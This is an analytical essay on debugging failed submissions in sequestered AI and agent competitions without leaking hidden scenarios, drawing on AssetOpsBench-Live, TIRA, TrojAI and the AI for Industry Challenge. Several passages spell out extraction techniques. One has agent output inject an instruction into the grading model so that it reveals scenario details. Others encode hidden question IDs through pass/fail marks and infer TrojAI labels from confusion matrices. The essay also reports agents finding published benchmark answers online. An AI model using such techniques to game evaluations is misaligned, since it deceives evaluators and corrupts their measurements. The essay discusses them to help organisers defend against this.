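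Some difficulties would remain even with a better solver. Language models often give different answers to the same prompt, so a substitute might not reproduce the failure. Many agents also fail by making a bad decision rather than crashing, which leaves the solver with no crash to target.

Evaluators could still use the method on the ordinary code around the model. They would record the model's reply, treat it as the input, and solve for a different reply that crashes the code in the same place. The pulse fault is simpler because the crashing code reads the casualty record directly.

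### AssetOpsBench-Live's failure summaries

When an agent fails without crashing, the evaluators can describe what went wrong instead of returning part of the log. *AssetOpsBench-Live* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform that writes such descriptions automatically. The industrial maintenance competition discussed earlier ran on this platform.

A team submits a package with one Python file and one settings file. The platform checks the package and runs the agent on one public scenario and several hidden ones. A language model grades the agent on six criteria: task completion, data retrieval, verification of results, order of actions, clarity and hallucination. The team never sees the trajectories. The platform turns them into a list of failure categories as follows:

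1. It starts with the trajectories and an initial list of known failure categories.
2. A language model reads the trajectories and describes the errors in them.
3. The platform matches each error to a known category where it can.
4. If any errors are left over, it groups similar ones into clusters and adds each cluster to the list as a new category.
5. It returns the extended list, or the initial one if every error had a match.

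In the published example, run 371162 covered 11 hidden scenarios. The agent's scores, presumably counts out of 11, were 6 for task completion, 6 for retrieval, 7 for verification, 8 for order of actions, 9 for clarity and 2 for hallucination, where lower is better. The platform sorted the agent's failures into six clusters. The agent had the most trouble with missing data, followed by checking its output and using its tools.

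"Trouble with missing data" would be a good hint for the team with the pulse fault. Its programmers would know to check how the agent handles gaps in a record, but they wouldn't learn which field was empty or anything else about the child.

The competition gave teams more detail than this. In their retrospective, Patel and colleagues reproduce a report that marks each of the 11 development questions as a pass or fail on six criteria. The agent in that report passed question 5 on clarity but failed it on the other five criteria. The questions kept the same numbers across submissions, so the team could change its agent and see whether question 5 improved. This makes the report much more useful, but it also lets a team tune its agent to a question it has never read. The 66 marks can carry up to 66 bits per submission, though the actual amount is lower because results on the six criteria tend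 to be correlated.

### Whether the summaries help

There is little evidence that summaries like these help teams. The platform's developers found that nearly 10% of failures in multi-agent tasks came from agents that didn't ask clarifying questions. They traced the problem in their own open-source agent and added support for asking such questions. The agent's score rose from 59% to 66% with the language model LLaMA-4 Maverick and from 44% to 61% with LLaMA-3-405B.

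The gains of 7 and 17 points show that it helps to know why an agent fails. But the developers had built the benchmark and were working on their own agent, so they could look at whatever they needed. An outside team given only the name of a failure category might not have found the same fix.

The competition doesn't settle the question either, because it had no comparison group without feedback. Most teams reached their best score within five finished submissions. One team made 31 submissions in the planning track and didn't improve after the fifth.

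Feedback on categories may encourage the wrong fixes. One planning entry added explicit instructions against hallucination, one of the six criteria, and scored 71.43% on the development scenarios but 45.45% on the final ones. Patel and colleagues suggest that such instructions suppress errors common in the development set and introduce new ones elsewhere. This is plausible, but the evidence is a single entry, and the drop amounts to about three of the 11 final scenarios. Organisers could learn more by giving summaries to a random half of the teams and comparing the two halves on new scenarios.

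### Whether the development scenarios were secret

Accounts of the competition differ on how much of the material was secret. The description of the platform treats all but one of the scenarios as hidden. The retrospective states in one place that the organisers drew the 11 development scenarios from a public pool of 141, and in another that they never disclosed the wording to teams. The pool was public, since Patel, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AssetOpsBench*, describe those scenarios as open source. The most likely explanation is that anyone could read the scenarios in the pool, but the organisers didn't reveal which 11 they had chosen.

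In that case the selection was the only secret, and a team could have worked it out from the feedback. A submitted program has to read each question to answer it, so it could look the question up in the public pool and write its number, from 1 to 141, in binary. It would then give a clear answer if the first binary digit was 1 and gibberish if it was 0, and the team could read the digit from the mark for clarity. Eight submissions, one for each digit, would identify all 11 questions, because eight binary digits can distinguish 256 numbers. A few repeats would correct any grading errors, and each team had 50 attempts. There is no sign that any team did this.

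The final scenarios may not have been entirely new either. Eight of the 11 name equipment that also appears in the development scenarios, and all 11 have numbers from the same question bank, although the retrospective describes them as novel and drawn from unseen classes of equipment. The final phase was therefore probably a weaker check on tuning than the organisers intended.

### Summaries that repeat the scenario

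A language model that writes a failure summary has the whole trajectory as input, so the summary can repeat details from the scenario. The platform's developers say that their reports reveal no scenarios or underlying data, but they don't describe any test of this.

The length of the text gives some idea of the risk. The retrospective counts 36,884 diagnosed failures, with 999 different titles and 3,183 different descriptions. The descriptions average 136 characters. One development question, which asks for a particular machine's work orders in 2017, has only 55, so an average description could quote it in full twice. The example report is much safer because it contains only cluster names and titles, and the titles average only 26 characters.

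Even 26 characters can reveal too much when a scenario's difficulty lies in a single fact. One public AssetOpsBench question asks for a forecast of a chiller's energy use. The correct response is that there isn't enough data, because the chiller wasn't running. The 25-character title "Forecast for idle chiller" would give away the answer.

A team could also try to extract details on purpose. The diagnosing model reads text that the agent wrote, which could include an instruction to put the machine's name in the title. The organisers acknowledge that they didn't test the inputs to their grading model against attacks.

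New categories carry the most risk because the platform builds them from hidden trajectories. The evaluators could fix the list of titles before the run and have the model choose only from that list, which would turn the summary into a longer list of error codes. Or they could have someone who knows the scenarios approve each new title before a team sees it. Teams would probably lose little, because the most common title in the competition was "Lack of Final Answer" and more than three quarters of the failures came under the general heading of unfinished answers.

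Summaries can be wrong, and they can also reveal too much. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed agent runs and had experts mark the step that caused each failure. They then tested whether language models could find that step, given the full trace and the correct answer to the task. The best method that worked from the trace alone was right 30% of the time. Removing the agents' inputs and the description of the system lowered its accuracy to 17%. Letting the model rerun the agent raised it to 33%.

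Evaluators therefore have good reason to diagnose failures themselves, because a team with a redacted trace would find it even harder. But a summary that names the wrong step can waste days of a team's work. The same method identified the responsible component, such as the planner or a tool, 66% of the time. Evaluators who rely on a model might therefore name the component and leave out the step. Omitting the step also reveals less about the scenario.

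### Encrypted traces

People who run public benchmarks face a milder form of this problem. They want outsiders to be able to read agent traces, but later models may train on public traces, and agents may look up the answers during a test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports eight cases in which an agent on a web-research benchmark came across the published answer online.

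Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* now covers 26,597 agent runs and publishes the complete traces in encrypted form. According to the project's website, the encryption guards against automated scraping, and the decryption script is available to everyone. This should stop indiscriminate scrapers, but not a person willing to spend a few minutes decrypting the traces. That is reasonable for a public benchmark, but it would not protect a sequestered scenario from a team that wanted to read it.

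Open traces have exposed serious mistakes. Kapoor and colleagues found in their own logs that one agent for airline customer service had benchmark examples in its instructions, and they dropped its results. They also found that agents had met an obstacle, such as a crashing browser or an unavailable file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks on three benchmarks. Liu found the airline grading fault and three other errors using only public files, without running an agent. An outsider could not have found these errors if only scores had been published. The leaderboard's maintainers reproduced the three errors that concerned them and disclosed them within five weeks.

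Evaluators who have to withhold traces can at least release them later. They could encrypt each trace with a key that only they hold, give the team the encrypted file straight after the run, and publish the key when they retire the scenarios. The team couldn't use the traces for debugging until then, but it could eventually check the evaluators' account of what went wrong against a record that the evaluators couldn't change after handing it over. The evaluators could also give an independent auditor the key earlier.

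## Debugging by the evaluators, reruns and equal treatment

When only the evaluators may read the full log, they have to do most of the debugging themselves. They need to find the fault and then show it to the team using material that isn't secret. For the triage agent that crashes on a casualty with no pulse value, they could proceed as follows:

1. Reproduce the failure by running the same container on the same scenario on the isolated machine. Save the log before resetting the machine.
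2. Decide whether the fault lies with the evaluators, the interface, a resource limit or the system. If it is the evaluators' own fault, repair it and leave the team's program alone.
3. Find the smallest input that triggers the crash, by removing or replacing parts of the scenario for as long as the crash continues.
4. Recreate the crash on a public scenario. Here, that means deleting the pulse value from a rehearsal casualty and checking that the agent stops at the same line.
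5. Send the team the public case. If no public case triggers the fault, send an excerpt of the log after a second person who knows the scenarios has reviewed it.
6. Record exactly what the team received, and when.

The third step can be quick. Suppose the test has 12 scenarios with six probes each, and one of the 72 probes crashes the agent. The evaluators can find that probe in at most seven runs by running half the probes, keeping whichever half contains the crash, and repeating. If the casualty's record has 12 optional fields, they can find the one responsible in at most four more runs by replacing half of the remaining candidates with ordinary values each time.

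Debugging takes much longer if the agent is unpredictable. If it crashes on only one run in five, the evaluators need 14 clean runs before they can be 95% confident that they have removed the cause. Eleven debugging steps could then take as many as 154 runs.

The team can still guess from the public case that a hidden casualty has no pulse value, but it learns nothing about the child's age or condition, or about the choice that the evaluators score. The evaluators can reveal less by sending a whole rehearsal set with many combinations of missing values and telling the team that its agent crashes on at least one case in it. If the agent also crashes when the age is missing, the team will repair both faults without knowing which one occurred in the test.

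### How four platforms handle requests for logs

Grand Challenge hides logs from participants by default. Organisers can open a failed submission and follow links to the log of each failed job. They may share a log that contains no sensitive information, but must first review it carefully.

Organisers need to know they have this access. In *Troubleshooting failed submissions*, dbalata (2021) described an algorithm that worked on a sample image but failed on the hidden ones. An organiser replied within 20 minutes but could say only that the first image had caused a crash, because they hadn't noticed the menu entry for logs. Platform staff then posted the last lines of the log, which showed that the program had stopped after 76 of 77 steps.

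Within two days of asking for help, dbalata found the fault by running the container locally. The code assumed that every batch would be full, which was true of the sample image only because it divided evenly into batches. The posted log lines were a good choice because the step count hinted that the problem was in the last batch and revealed little more than the rough size of one image. The local run also produced a useful stack trace that the platform's log lacked, so recreating a fault on public data can be more informative than reading the hidden log.

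Tushar Patel learned from an excerpt posted by Synapse staff that a container had failed because it tried to download software during the run, when it had no network access. The next submission failed with the same error, and staff suggested a command for testing the container locally with the network off. Such a test would probably have caught both failures without using any of the team's five submissions. Patel then ran a local test successfully, but the following submission also failed and Patel had to ask for another excerpt.

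AIcrowd staff fetch logs case by case. They asked felipe_b to make a new submission before they would look up the log. Other participants in the same thread had similar failures. One worked out that the program had run out of graphics memory, but had already lost the last day's two submissions. An "out of memory" message would have revealed very little about the test data and might have prevented both losses.

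TIRA, a platform for research competitions, includes the review in every run. *TIRA Integrated Research Architecture* (Potthast, Gollub and colleagues, 2019) explains that TIRA copies a team's virtual machine (a simulated computer) and disconnects the copy from the internet before giving it the hidden data. After the run, TIRA saves the output and deletes the copy, so no hidden data can remain in a temporary file.

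TIRA withholds the full output of a run on hidden data from the team unless an organiser concludes that it reveals nothing important about the test data. In the published example, the team sees only the last 100 characters of printed text, with "XXX" in place of each score. An organiser sees everything, checks for missing files, invalid output and error messages, and can write a short comment for the team.

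Potthast and colleagues say that checking a run for errors usually takes a couple of seconds. That is long enough to spot an empty file, but not a scenario that a program has disguised as debugging output. Organisers therefore need to check much more carefully before they release anything.

TIRA's *Organizing Tasks* also suggests ways to reduce the number of requests. It advises organisers to write grading programs that report what is wrong with an invalid run instead of crashing. It recommends publishing a working example with a small data sample, which may be artificial, so that a team whose submission fails has something to compare it with.

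### The cost in staff time

TIRA's developers learned how much work debugging takes when they ran PAN, a group of competitions on detecting plagiarism and identifying or profiling authors. In 2013 the organisers ran all 58 submitted programs themselves. They tried each one on a very small sample, then public data, then the test data. When a program failed, they emailed the team and invited it to submit a repaired version.

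Gollub, Potthast and colleagues (2013), in *Recent Trends in Digital Text Forensics and its Evaluation*, counted 118 errors affecting 39 of the 46 teams. One team had ten errors.

| Where the error arose | Errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running the program | 60 | The program ignored a required setting |
| Writing the output | 32 | The output had the wrong format |
| Reading the input | 13 | The program couldn't handle the text encoding |
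| The virtual machine | 13 | The machine had too little disk space or memory |

The organisers and teams exchanged 1,493 emails about these errors, or nearly 13 per error. If the organisers spent three minutes reading or writing each one, the emails alone took them about 75 hours. Gollub and colleagues concluded that format checks and simpler data would prevent many of the input and output errors, and that teams could find many of the others by running tests themselves.

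The estimate is similar for the industrial maintenance competition. Diagnosing its 53 failed submissions by hand, at an assumed 45 minutes each, would have taken staff about 40 hours. One person could do that in a week, but it would take three people if every failure arrived in the last two days before a deadline. Automatic format checks had caught all 53 failures, however, so a program could have told the teams what was wrong. Staff should save their time for faults that only hidden data can trigger.

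Teams had been surprisingly patient with the emails, but PAN's organisers had become part of every team's debugging, so they decided to hand most of the work back to the teams. *Improving the Reproducibility of PAN's Shared Tasks* (Potthast, Gollub and colleagues, 2014) describes a web page from which each team could start its own runs and see filtered results.

After a 2017 language-processing competition on TIRA, 14 of the 36 participants answered a survey. Ten fully supported the platform, while the other four complained that debugging was too difficult or that they couldn't see enough of their runs. Participants who gave up may have been less likely to answer, so the share of all participants with complaints could be higher.

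### Delay and uneven help

Many teams start work shortly before the deadline, so their failures reach the evaluators all at once, and a slow reply can make a team miss the deadline. Menta (2021), in *doubt about runtime details TIRA infraestructure*, asked on 3 May whether a failed run was the participant's mistake or a problem with TIRA. The discussion was still going ten days later. Menta's run used training data, so the organisers could have shared the full log immediately without exposing a hidden test.

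Evaluators can extend a team's deadline by however long they take to diagnose a failure. They can also encourage teams to submit early. PAN's organisers offered early submitters a trial evaluation in 2013, and 18 of the 46 teams accepted. However, the trial used part of the final test data, so those teams got feedback on the real test that the others didn't. A trial on expendable scenarios would have provided the same incentive without giving feedback on the final test data.

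Help is also uneven when teams learn only what they ask about, as in the Alzheimer's challenge. Evaluators can avoid this by deciding who receives an answer according to what it contains:

| What the answer contains | Who should receive it |
|---|---|
| Something every program needs, such as a field name or a memory limit | All teams, at the same time |
| A fault in one team's code | That team, privately |
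| A fact about a hidden scenario | Nobody, if the team can make the repair without it; otherwise all teams |

Public forums make the first kind of answer easy to share, but they are a poor place for the second. The excerpt that Synapse staff posted for Wang exposed the team's work as well as the hidden data. Rivals could see several lines of the team's program, the nine features its model took as input, and its use of the median to fill in missing values. Wang had asked for the logs in a public thread, but that didn't mean agreeing to publish the code. Staff could have posted the missing columns for everyone and sent the rest privately.

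Even a private reply requires someone on the evaluators' staff to read the team's code. That person should not work on a competing system or advise a rival. *Towards transparency in NLP shared tasks* (2021) proposes a checklist for language processing competitions, on which organisers state whether they, the annotators and the evaluators can take part, and whether a mailing list keeps every participant informed of answers and changes.

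Staff should also limit how much they help. They can identify the line that fails, but if they write the fix, the team's score will depend partly on which staff member helped.

### What a team may change before a rerun

Evaluators should settle the rules for reruns before anyone needs one. Potthast and colleagues report that only two teams in the vandalism-detection task of the WSDM Cup 2017 had made a successful submission by the deadline, while others were still struggling to run their programs. The organisers accepted entries for up to eight more days, and five teams eventually succeeded. Some participants questioned whether the extension was fair.

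The organisers defended the extension by saying that it served scientific progress. It did give researchers more than twice as many systems to compare. But the top three teams received cash prizes, so the two teams that met the deadline would presumably both have won one if the organisers had enforced it. The organisers could have limited the prizes to those two teams and still published the late results separately for comparison.

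A rule for reruns can depend on the cause of the failure:

| Cause | Whether to allow a rerun | What may change |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator fault | Yes, for every affected team, even if it doesn't ask | The scenario, machine or harness |
| Interface mismatch | Yes, if the published format was wrong or unclear | Field names, formats and message handling |
| Resource limit | Only if the evaluators raise the limit for all teams | Nothing in the submission |
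| Fault in the system | Not for the official score, but possibly for a separate repaired score | The code that crashes, but not the method of making decisions |

A team should have to ask for a rerun before it sees its score. Otherwise teams will look for a fault if their score is disappointing but keep quiet if it is lucky.

The pulse fault is a difficult case because an ordinary repair would change how the agent makes decisions. A safer repair is to catch the error and return "no answer" for that probe. The agent can then finish the scenario, and the evaluators can score the missing answer under their published rule.

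To check that a team has changed only what the rule allows, the evaluators can compare the two versions:

1. Compute a digest of every file in both containers, and list the files that differ. The model's weights and instructions should be identical.
2. Have someone read the changed lines and match each one to the fault.
3. Run both versions on the rehearsal scenarios, and compare their decisions wherever the old version gave an answer.

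If the two versions agree on all 80 randomly chosen cases, the evaluators can be 95% confident that the versions would disagree on fewer than 3.7% of similar cases. An agent whose answers vary between runs needs to be run repeatedly, because even two copies of the same version will sometimes disagree.

Good records make these checks easier. *Continuous Integration for Reproducible Shared Tasks with TIRA.io*, by Fröbe, Wiegmann and colleagues, describes a newer version of TIRA in which a team can't alter a container after submitting it. The platform records every run in a version-control system, which keeps the history of a set of files, so evaluators can tell which version produced which score.

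One rerun per fault is usually enough, because every further attempt gives the team more information about the hidden scenarios. The evaluators should repeat only the scenarios that failed. If they repeat the whole test and keep the better score, the team gains from luck. When an agent's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the better of two runs is, on average, about 1.1 points above the agent's mean score.

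Before the rerun, the evaluators should tell every team what kind of fault they found and what repair they will accept. Any other team with the same fault can then ask for the same treatment, including one that hadn't realised its low score might come from a crash.

### Arbitration in the AI Cyber Challenge

Some disputes won't fit any rule written in advance. For its AI Cyber Challenge, DARPA set out an arbitration process in an appendix to the scoring guide. It covers problems that arise during a round and that the organisers can't resolve, or on which they want the teams' views. The organisers first take the problem and some possible solutions to DARPA's leadership, which can simply choose one. If the leadership prefers to consult the teams, the process continues as follows:

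1. The organisers post a description of the problem in a channel that all the finalists can read, with a fixed list of options.
2. The teams have 24 hours to review it.
3. The leader of each team emails the team's vote to DARPA.
4. DARPA counts the votes, and its programme manager breaks any tie.
5. DARPA tells the teams and organisers what it has decided.

DARPA says the process is meant to avoid the appearance that the organisers are biased. It also gives every team the same description of the problem at the same time, and the teams don't see one another's votes.

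The process is less suited to deciding whether one team deserves a rerun. The other six finalists would be voting on whether to help a rival, so each would have a reason to refuse. In the WSDM Cup, most teams would have had a reason to agree, because those still struggling outnumbered the two that had finished. A vote works better on questions that affect all teams similarly, such as whether to drop a broken scenario. An independent panel that doesn't know the teams' names or scores would be a better judge of a single team's request.

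A team with a stalled system could also lose a sixth of the scored round during the review period alone. A vote would be of little use in a programme with few teams. If In the Moment's two main algorithm teams disagreed, for example, the programme manager would decide.

Evaluators who copy this process for a sequestered test must also describe the problem without revealing the scenario. A statement such as "A scenario contains a value outside the published range" is usually enough for a vote, so the casualty's record can stay secret.

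### Recording and reporting what teams received

The evaluators should keep a register of everything they disclose. An entry for the pulse fault might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Submission | Team C, with the digest of its container |
| Failure | Crash in scenario 7, probe 3 |
| Sent to the team | A public casualty record with the pulse removed |
| Approved by | The evaluator who found the fault and a second reviewer |
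| What it reveals | A hidden casualty may have no pulse value |
| Sent to all teams | A reminder that any optional field may be missing |
| Outcome | The agent now returns "no answer"; scenario 7 rerun once |

The register lets evaluators notice when several answers that are harmless on their own together describe a scenario. It also helps them treat the next team with the same fault the same way. They have to keep the register secret until they retire the scenarios, because it describes where the hidden difficulties are.

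The final report can disclose much of this without identifying any scenario. For each team, it should give the number and kinds of failures, the help received, any change to the submission, and the scores before and after the repair. Suppose an agent matches its target on 27 of 40 probes and crashes on four because of a message-format fault. After a permitted repair, it completes those four and matches on three of them. The report should give both 67.5% "as submitted" and 75% "after one repair to the message format". A buyer who needs a dependable product may care more about the lower figure, while a researcher comparing decision methods may prefer the higher one.

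The report should also include the teams' own explanations of their failures. In the AI Cyber Challenge, Zhang and colleagues had the organisers' database and the source code of all seven systems, but they relied on the teams' analyses to explain several breakdowns. For example, the Lacrosse team identified the memory failure that stopped its system. Evaluators should ask for these explanations soon after the run, while the engineers remember what happened.

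Once the scenarios are retired, the evaluators can publish the register and the logs, with any private code or personal data removed. Teams could then check whether their rivals received more help than they did. Fröbe and colleagues note that organisers can publish a competition's complete TIRA archive after it ends, including the runs and logs.

### When a scenario leaks

A reviewer will eventually miss a leak. If it is in a public post, the evaluators should take the post down at once but assume that every team has read it. If it is in a private message, they should ask the team which people have seen it and whether anyone has used it.

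The evaluators then have to decide whether the scenario is still usable. Knowing only that some casualty has no pulse value helps a team little, particularly if the evaluators tell all the other teams too. But a team that has seen the casualty's condition and the available options can set its agent's answer in advance. The evaluators should retire the scenario if a team could now do that for any scored probe.

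Retiring a leaked scenario needn't invalidate earlier results. If a team froze its system before the leak, it couldn't have tuned that version to the scenario, and the evaluators can confirm which version they ran from the digests and dates in the register. For later versions, the evaluators should leave the scenario out of every team's score, including the scores of teams that never saw it.

It is better to share the scenario with every team as practice material and stop scoring it. Continuing to score it would be fair, but all the teams could practise on it, and their results would no longer show how their systems handle an unfamiliar case.

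A replacement takes time if trusted humans have to answer its probes first, so evaluators should prepare spares. For a test with 12 scenarios, three for each of four attributes, one spare per attribute would raise the total to 16 and give the experts a third more work. Without spares, a single leak would leave only two scenarios to measure the affected attribute.

If a team extracted the scenario on purpose, the evaluators may also need to disqualify its affected submissions, as the CityLearn organisers did. The rules should forbid extraction explicitly from the start and require teams to report any hidden data they receive by accident. A team that reports a leak promptly should face no penalty, since the evaluators might not otherwise find out.

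## Run-only containers that return no output

To avoid leaks like these, evaluators can use a run-only submission, which returns none of the container's output. A strict version works as follows:

1. Freeze the container and record its digest.
2. Copy it to a machine with no network connection.
3. Attach the scenarios as read-only files, and give the container an empty scratch folder for temporary work.
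4. Run the container on each scenario, and accept an answer only in a fixed format, such as a single number.
5. Discard anything else the container prints, or seal it in a file that the team can't read.
6. Wipe the scratch folder after each scenario.
7. Compute the score from the harness's own record.

Read-only files stop a program from leaving notes among the scenarios for a later run, and wiping the scratch folder stops it from carrying data from one scenario to the next. If the triage agent crashed on the missing pulse value, the harness would record "no answer" for that probe and the team would never see the stack trace.

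### What TrojAI's server still returns

NIST's evaluation of trojan detectors is close to this arrangement. According to NIST's *Submission*, the server copies each detector into a virtual machine with no network, read-only test data and a 1.5-terabyte scratch drive, then runs it once on each hidden model to get a single probability. NIST suppresses all of the container's own logging to prevent a program from leaking data about the sequestered models.

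The team still receives a score, a harness log and a confusion matrix. The log lists the models for which the detector gave no result and NIST entered its default probability instead. If the same few models are listed after every submission, something about them probably crashes the detector. If the listed models are the last ones the server reached, the detector probably ran out of time.

A confusion matrix counts how many trojaned models the detector flagged and missed at a given threshold, and how many clean models it flagged and cleared. NIST provides these counts at 101 thresholds, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01. Suppose a detector flags 61 trojaned models and 9 clean ones at a threshold of 0.30, but 60 and 9 at 0.31. Exactly one trojaned model must have received a probability between those two values. The team can repeat this for each pair of neighbouring thresholds to find out whether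 its detector narrowly missed trojaned models or confidently called them clean. This matters because the scoring formula gives a penalty of 3.91 for assigning a trojaned model a probability of 0.02, but only 0.80 for assigning it 0.45.

The log and the matrix together can reveal more than either does alone, including an entry in the answer key. Suppose the detector crashes on one model, giving no result, and never outputs 0.50 for any other. If the matrix includes default values, the missing model is the only one at 0.50, and the counts show whether it contains a trojan.

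A team could exploit the matrix much more thoroughly by having its program compute a number from each model's file and use that number to pick one of 100 probabilities. If every model at a given probability were trojaned, a later version of the program could recognise those models by the same number and answer correctly. In a test with 100 trojaned and 100 clean models, each model has a 37% chance (0.99¹⁰⁰) of sharing its probability with no model of the opposite kind. The team would therefore learn about 73 of the 200 labels from one submission, and about 99% of them (1 − 0.634¹⁰) from ten submissions with different formulas.

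NIST would probably notice. Randomly scattered probabilities have an average loss of 1.0, which is worse than always answering 0.5, and NIST limits how often teams can submit. It also requires each container to identify the version of the source code behind it. But the example shows how much information remains after the container's log is gone. With those 200 models, the matrix alone can carry up to 392 bits, compared with 2.6 bits for one of six status words:

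2 × log₂(C(200, 100)) = 391.7 bits

Here C(200, 100) is the number of ways to distribute 100 models among the 101 bands that the thresholds define, and the factor of 2 covers the trojaned and clean models.

"No output" therefore usually means limited output. NIST blocks printing, the easiest way to copy the contents of a hidden model. It still returns detailed results because researchers need them to improve their detectors, but someone could use those results to work out the answer key more slowly.

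### Holding back scores until the close

Evaluators can mostly prevent teams from using scores to guide revisions by withholding scores on the sequestered scenarios until submissions close. In a 2026 contest on diagnosing faults in telecommunications networks, teams saw a public leaderboard while the contest was open, and the private evaluation took place after it closed. Scores released after the deadline can still guide revisions if the evaluators use the same scenarios again the next year.

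The drawback is that a team may discover an interface mismatch too late to repair it. In the telecommunications contest, teams had submitted only predictions. The day before the contest closed, a participant asked in *How will the Private Leaderboard be scored* (2026) when and how to submit the models and code. The 2020 contest on generalisation handled this better by letting teams repair their programs before the final run.

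Evaluators can also confirm that a run worked without releasing its score. If they report only whether the harness received every answer, they reveal at most one bit of information per run, and a team with a broken container can ask for help before submissions close.

### Blank logs in the AI for Industry Challenge

Intrinsic, an Alphabet robotics company, organised the 2026 AI for Industry Challenge, a contest in which robots plugged in cables for electronics assembly. In the qualification round, the robots and cables were simulated. The contest's published toolkit included the evaluation engine, so teams could test their containers on their own computers. Many containers worked there but failed on the submission portal, which returned blank or nearly blank logs.

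The portal showed how long each run lasted, so teams compared times on a public forum. *Error during submission*, a thread on that forum, describes failures after 130 to 140 seconds, and another team reported about 150. The time was 334 seconds in *Submissions fail at 334s with empty stdout/stderr* (2026) and 637 seconds in *Submissions fail at ~637s with empty stdout*. In *Need Detailed Submission Failure Logs*, a team waited about 800 seconds for its run to fail, although the same program finished in two minutes on the team's own machine.

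Several teams had runs fail after 637 seconds, which suggested that the harness was reaching a fixed limit. But one team, DevicetoCloud, reported in *Error Outputs on Submissions* that its five submissions, each a different container, had failed without logs after 637, 296, 185, 132 and 126 seconds. Elapsed time can reveal information about a scenario, but here honest teams could learn very little from it about their own programs.

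The most useful explanation came from a participant who had solved the problem. *Fixed submission failing on Portal* traced the failures to two features of the harness:

- The engine gave each program 30 seconds to appear on the robot's internal network. Python normally loads the libraries named at the top of a file before it runs the rest, so a program with large libraries could use up the 30 seconds before it appeared. Moving those imports into a later function let the program appear first and load its libraries under a separate 60-second limit.
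- The engine measured the task's time limit on the simulator's clock, which can run much more slowly than a real one. Another team found that a one-second pause on the simulator's clock had taken about 94 real seconds while the simulated world was loading.

Other teams confirmed that moving the imports worked. In the thread on 637-second failures, a participant named jennifer described a more laborious method and compared it to a "stab in the dark". Jennifer's team moved all its loading into the cable-insertion task, got a working submission, and then moved parts back a few at a time to see what would break.

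Slow imports did not explain every failure. The team that started that thread had already moved its imports and switched to the simulator's clock, and its program took only about five seconds to start locally. Another participant traced a blank result to an access key they had pasted incorrectly. Open Robotics (2026), which hosts the forum, lists a 13 May thread whose title reports a failure with default settings and a blank policy. A blank policy contains little that could fail, so this suggests a problem with the portal or the standard packaging.

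### Whether the blanks were policy or a fault

The blank engine logs were almost certainly a fault. The organisers announced in *Error Outputs on Submissions* that the evaluation logs were available and would be in the output file of each team's next submission, and some teams did find them there. The team Ploceus2026 received almost nothing for a submission on 9 May but a detailed engine log for another the next day (*Failed submission but an empty result and stderr file*, 2026).

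A secrecy policy would also be an odd explanation for some of the blank logs. *Empty Stdout File on Valid Submisison* (2026) describes a run that finished with good scores but had a blank log, with the team's name given as "N/A". The team whose run failed after 334 seconds got a "403 forbidden" error when it tried to open its error file. Blank logs continued until at least 14 May, the day before the deadline, when a participant asked in *Submission failed, stderr does not show anything* (2026) whether anyone could recover them.

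The output of the teams' own containers was missing even when the engine log was complete. In *Error/stdout outputs of `aic_model`*, jennifer guessed that this was by design and asked other teams to confirm it. A participant in *Error during submission* asked the organisers whether the lack of error logs was intended, and got no answer there. The organisers probably withheld the containers' output on purpose, since they also released the exact evaluation settings only after the round, but they don't seem to have told the teams that this was deliberate.

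Teams can't distinguish a withheld log from a lost one unless the evaluators tell them. The CityLearn organisers set a good example in *Removal of logs from Phase 2 runs* by announcing which logs they had switched off and why. Even a clear policy can leave teams confused. On AIcrowd, felipe_b found that even the validation logs, which staff allowed teams to see, were missing.

The harness can fix this by writing the same sentence, such as "log saved and withheld", every time it seals a log. The sentence reveals nothing about a scenario, and a team that gets no output knows to report a fault.

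### What silence costs the teams

A silent failure can easily look like a lack of skill. After moving its imports, Ploceus2026 scored 3 points, which it understood to be one point for a valid program in each of three trials. The team suspected that its insertion code had not run properly, because nothing the code printed appeared in the log. But if the portal always left out the container's output, those lines would be missing even if the code had run properly. The engine log for one trial recorded that the task had "succeeded" after about 36 seconds, followed by a score of 1 point. The team couldn't tell from this whether the robot had moved badly or hardly moved at all, and neither could anyone reading the leaderboard.

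Teams also wasted submissions looking for faults in the wrong place. One team used six or seven on what it thought was a problem with its algorithm, which at one submission a day would take about a week. In *Please allow more than one submission on deadline day*, participants asked for at least three attempts on the last day because so many of them were getting errors without logs.

The organisers refused to change the limit. They argued that a change would be unfair to teams that had planned around it, and that the contest's constraints were meant to simulate production environments. The fairness argument is reasonable, but the production argument is weak because engineers who run a robot in a factory can normally read its logs. If the portal had lost the logs, the affected teams also had a good case for replacement attempts.

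The organisers were more generous about another of their mistakes, which was closing the submission form seven hours before the official deadline. AI for Industry Challenge's *AIC Qualification Phase Results & Advancing Teams* explains that staff manually ran every container that teams had uploaded before the official deadline. One container uploaded after the form closed reached the top 30, so the organisers let 31 teams advance rather than displace one.

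Counting failed runs against a team's limit is particularly harsh when the team gets no error message. Thompson Challenge's *Results Submission* allows one submission a day, even if it fails because of a format error, whereas AIcrowd's *challenge rules* for an autonomous racing contest allow one successful submission a day.

When a program failed to start in the first trial, the AI for Industry organisers could have returned its entire start-up log and given the team another attempt without revealing the hidden scenarios. The engine log from Ploceus2026 shows that the engine checked whether the program was ready before it placed the task board and cable in the simulation. A program that failed this check in the first trial had therefore not yet been exposed to the hidden layout.

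Returning no output also favours teams with more engineering experience, who are more likely to suspect import times or build their own diagnostic tools. In Comsysto Reply's *Post-Qualification Contribution*, a two-person team reports that it could not tell from the scores why they had changed, even in its own tests. The team built a tool that extracted screenshots of important moments from a trial. It finished 65th of 160, so good tools were not enough to win, but a team without them would have had less information about its failures.

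The public forum reduced this advantage because anyone could read about the import fix. In the next phase, the AI for Industry Challenge closed the forum and directed questions to an email address. After that, a general fix could reach every team only if the organisers passed it on.

The effect of the blank logs on the ranking is hard to estimate because the organisers don't seem to have published how many submissions failed or why. The portal's submission numbers had reached 1,480 by 14 May, rising by about 80 a day in the preceding week.

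### When to return nothing

Run-only submission is defensible when a leak would do lasting harm, such as when the scenarios contain patients' records or took experts months to prepare. It is harder to justify when evaluators can easily replace a scenario, for example by moving a simulated task board.

The arrangement also depends on teams being able to rehearse on the same kind of machine used for the evaluation, with every time limit published. In the AI for Industry Challenge, teams had the evaluation engine but not the evaluation machine, so a program could load in seconds locally and still miss a start-up limit on the portal. A smoke test on the portal's machine, with full logs and a public task board, would probably have caught many of these failures.

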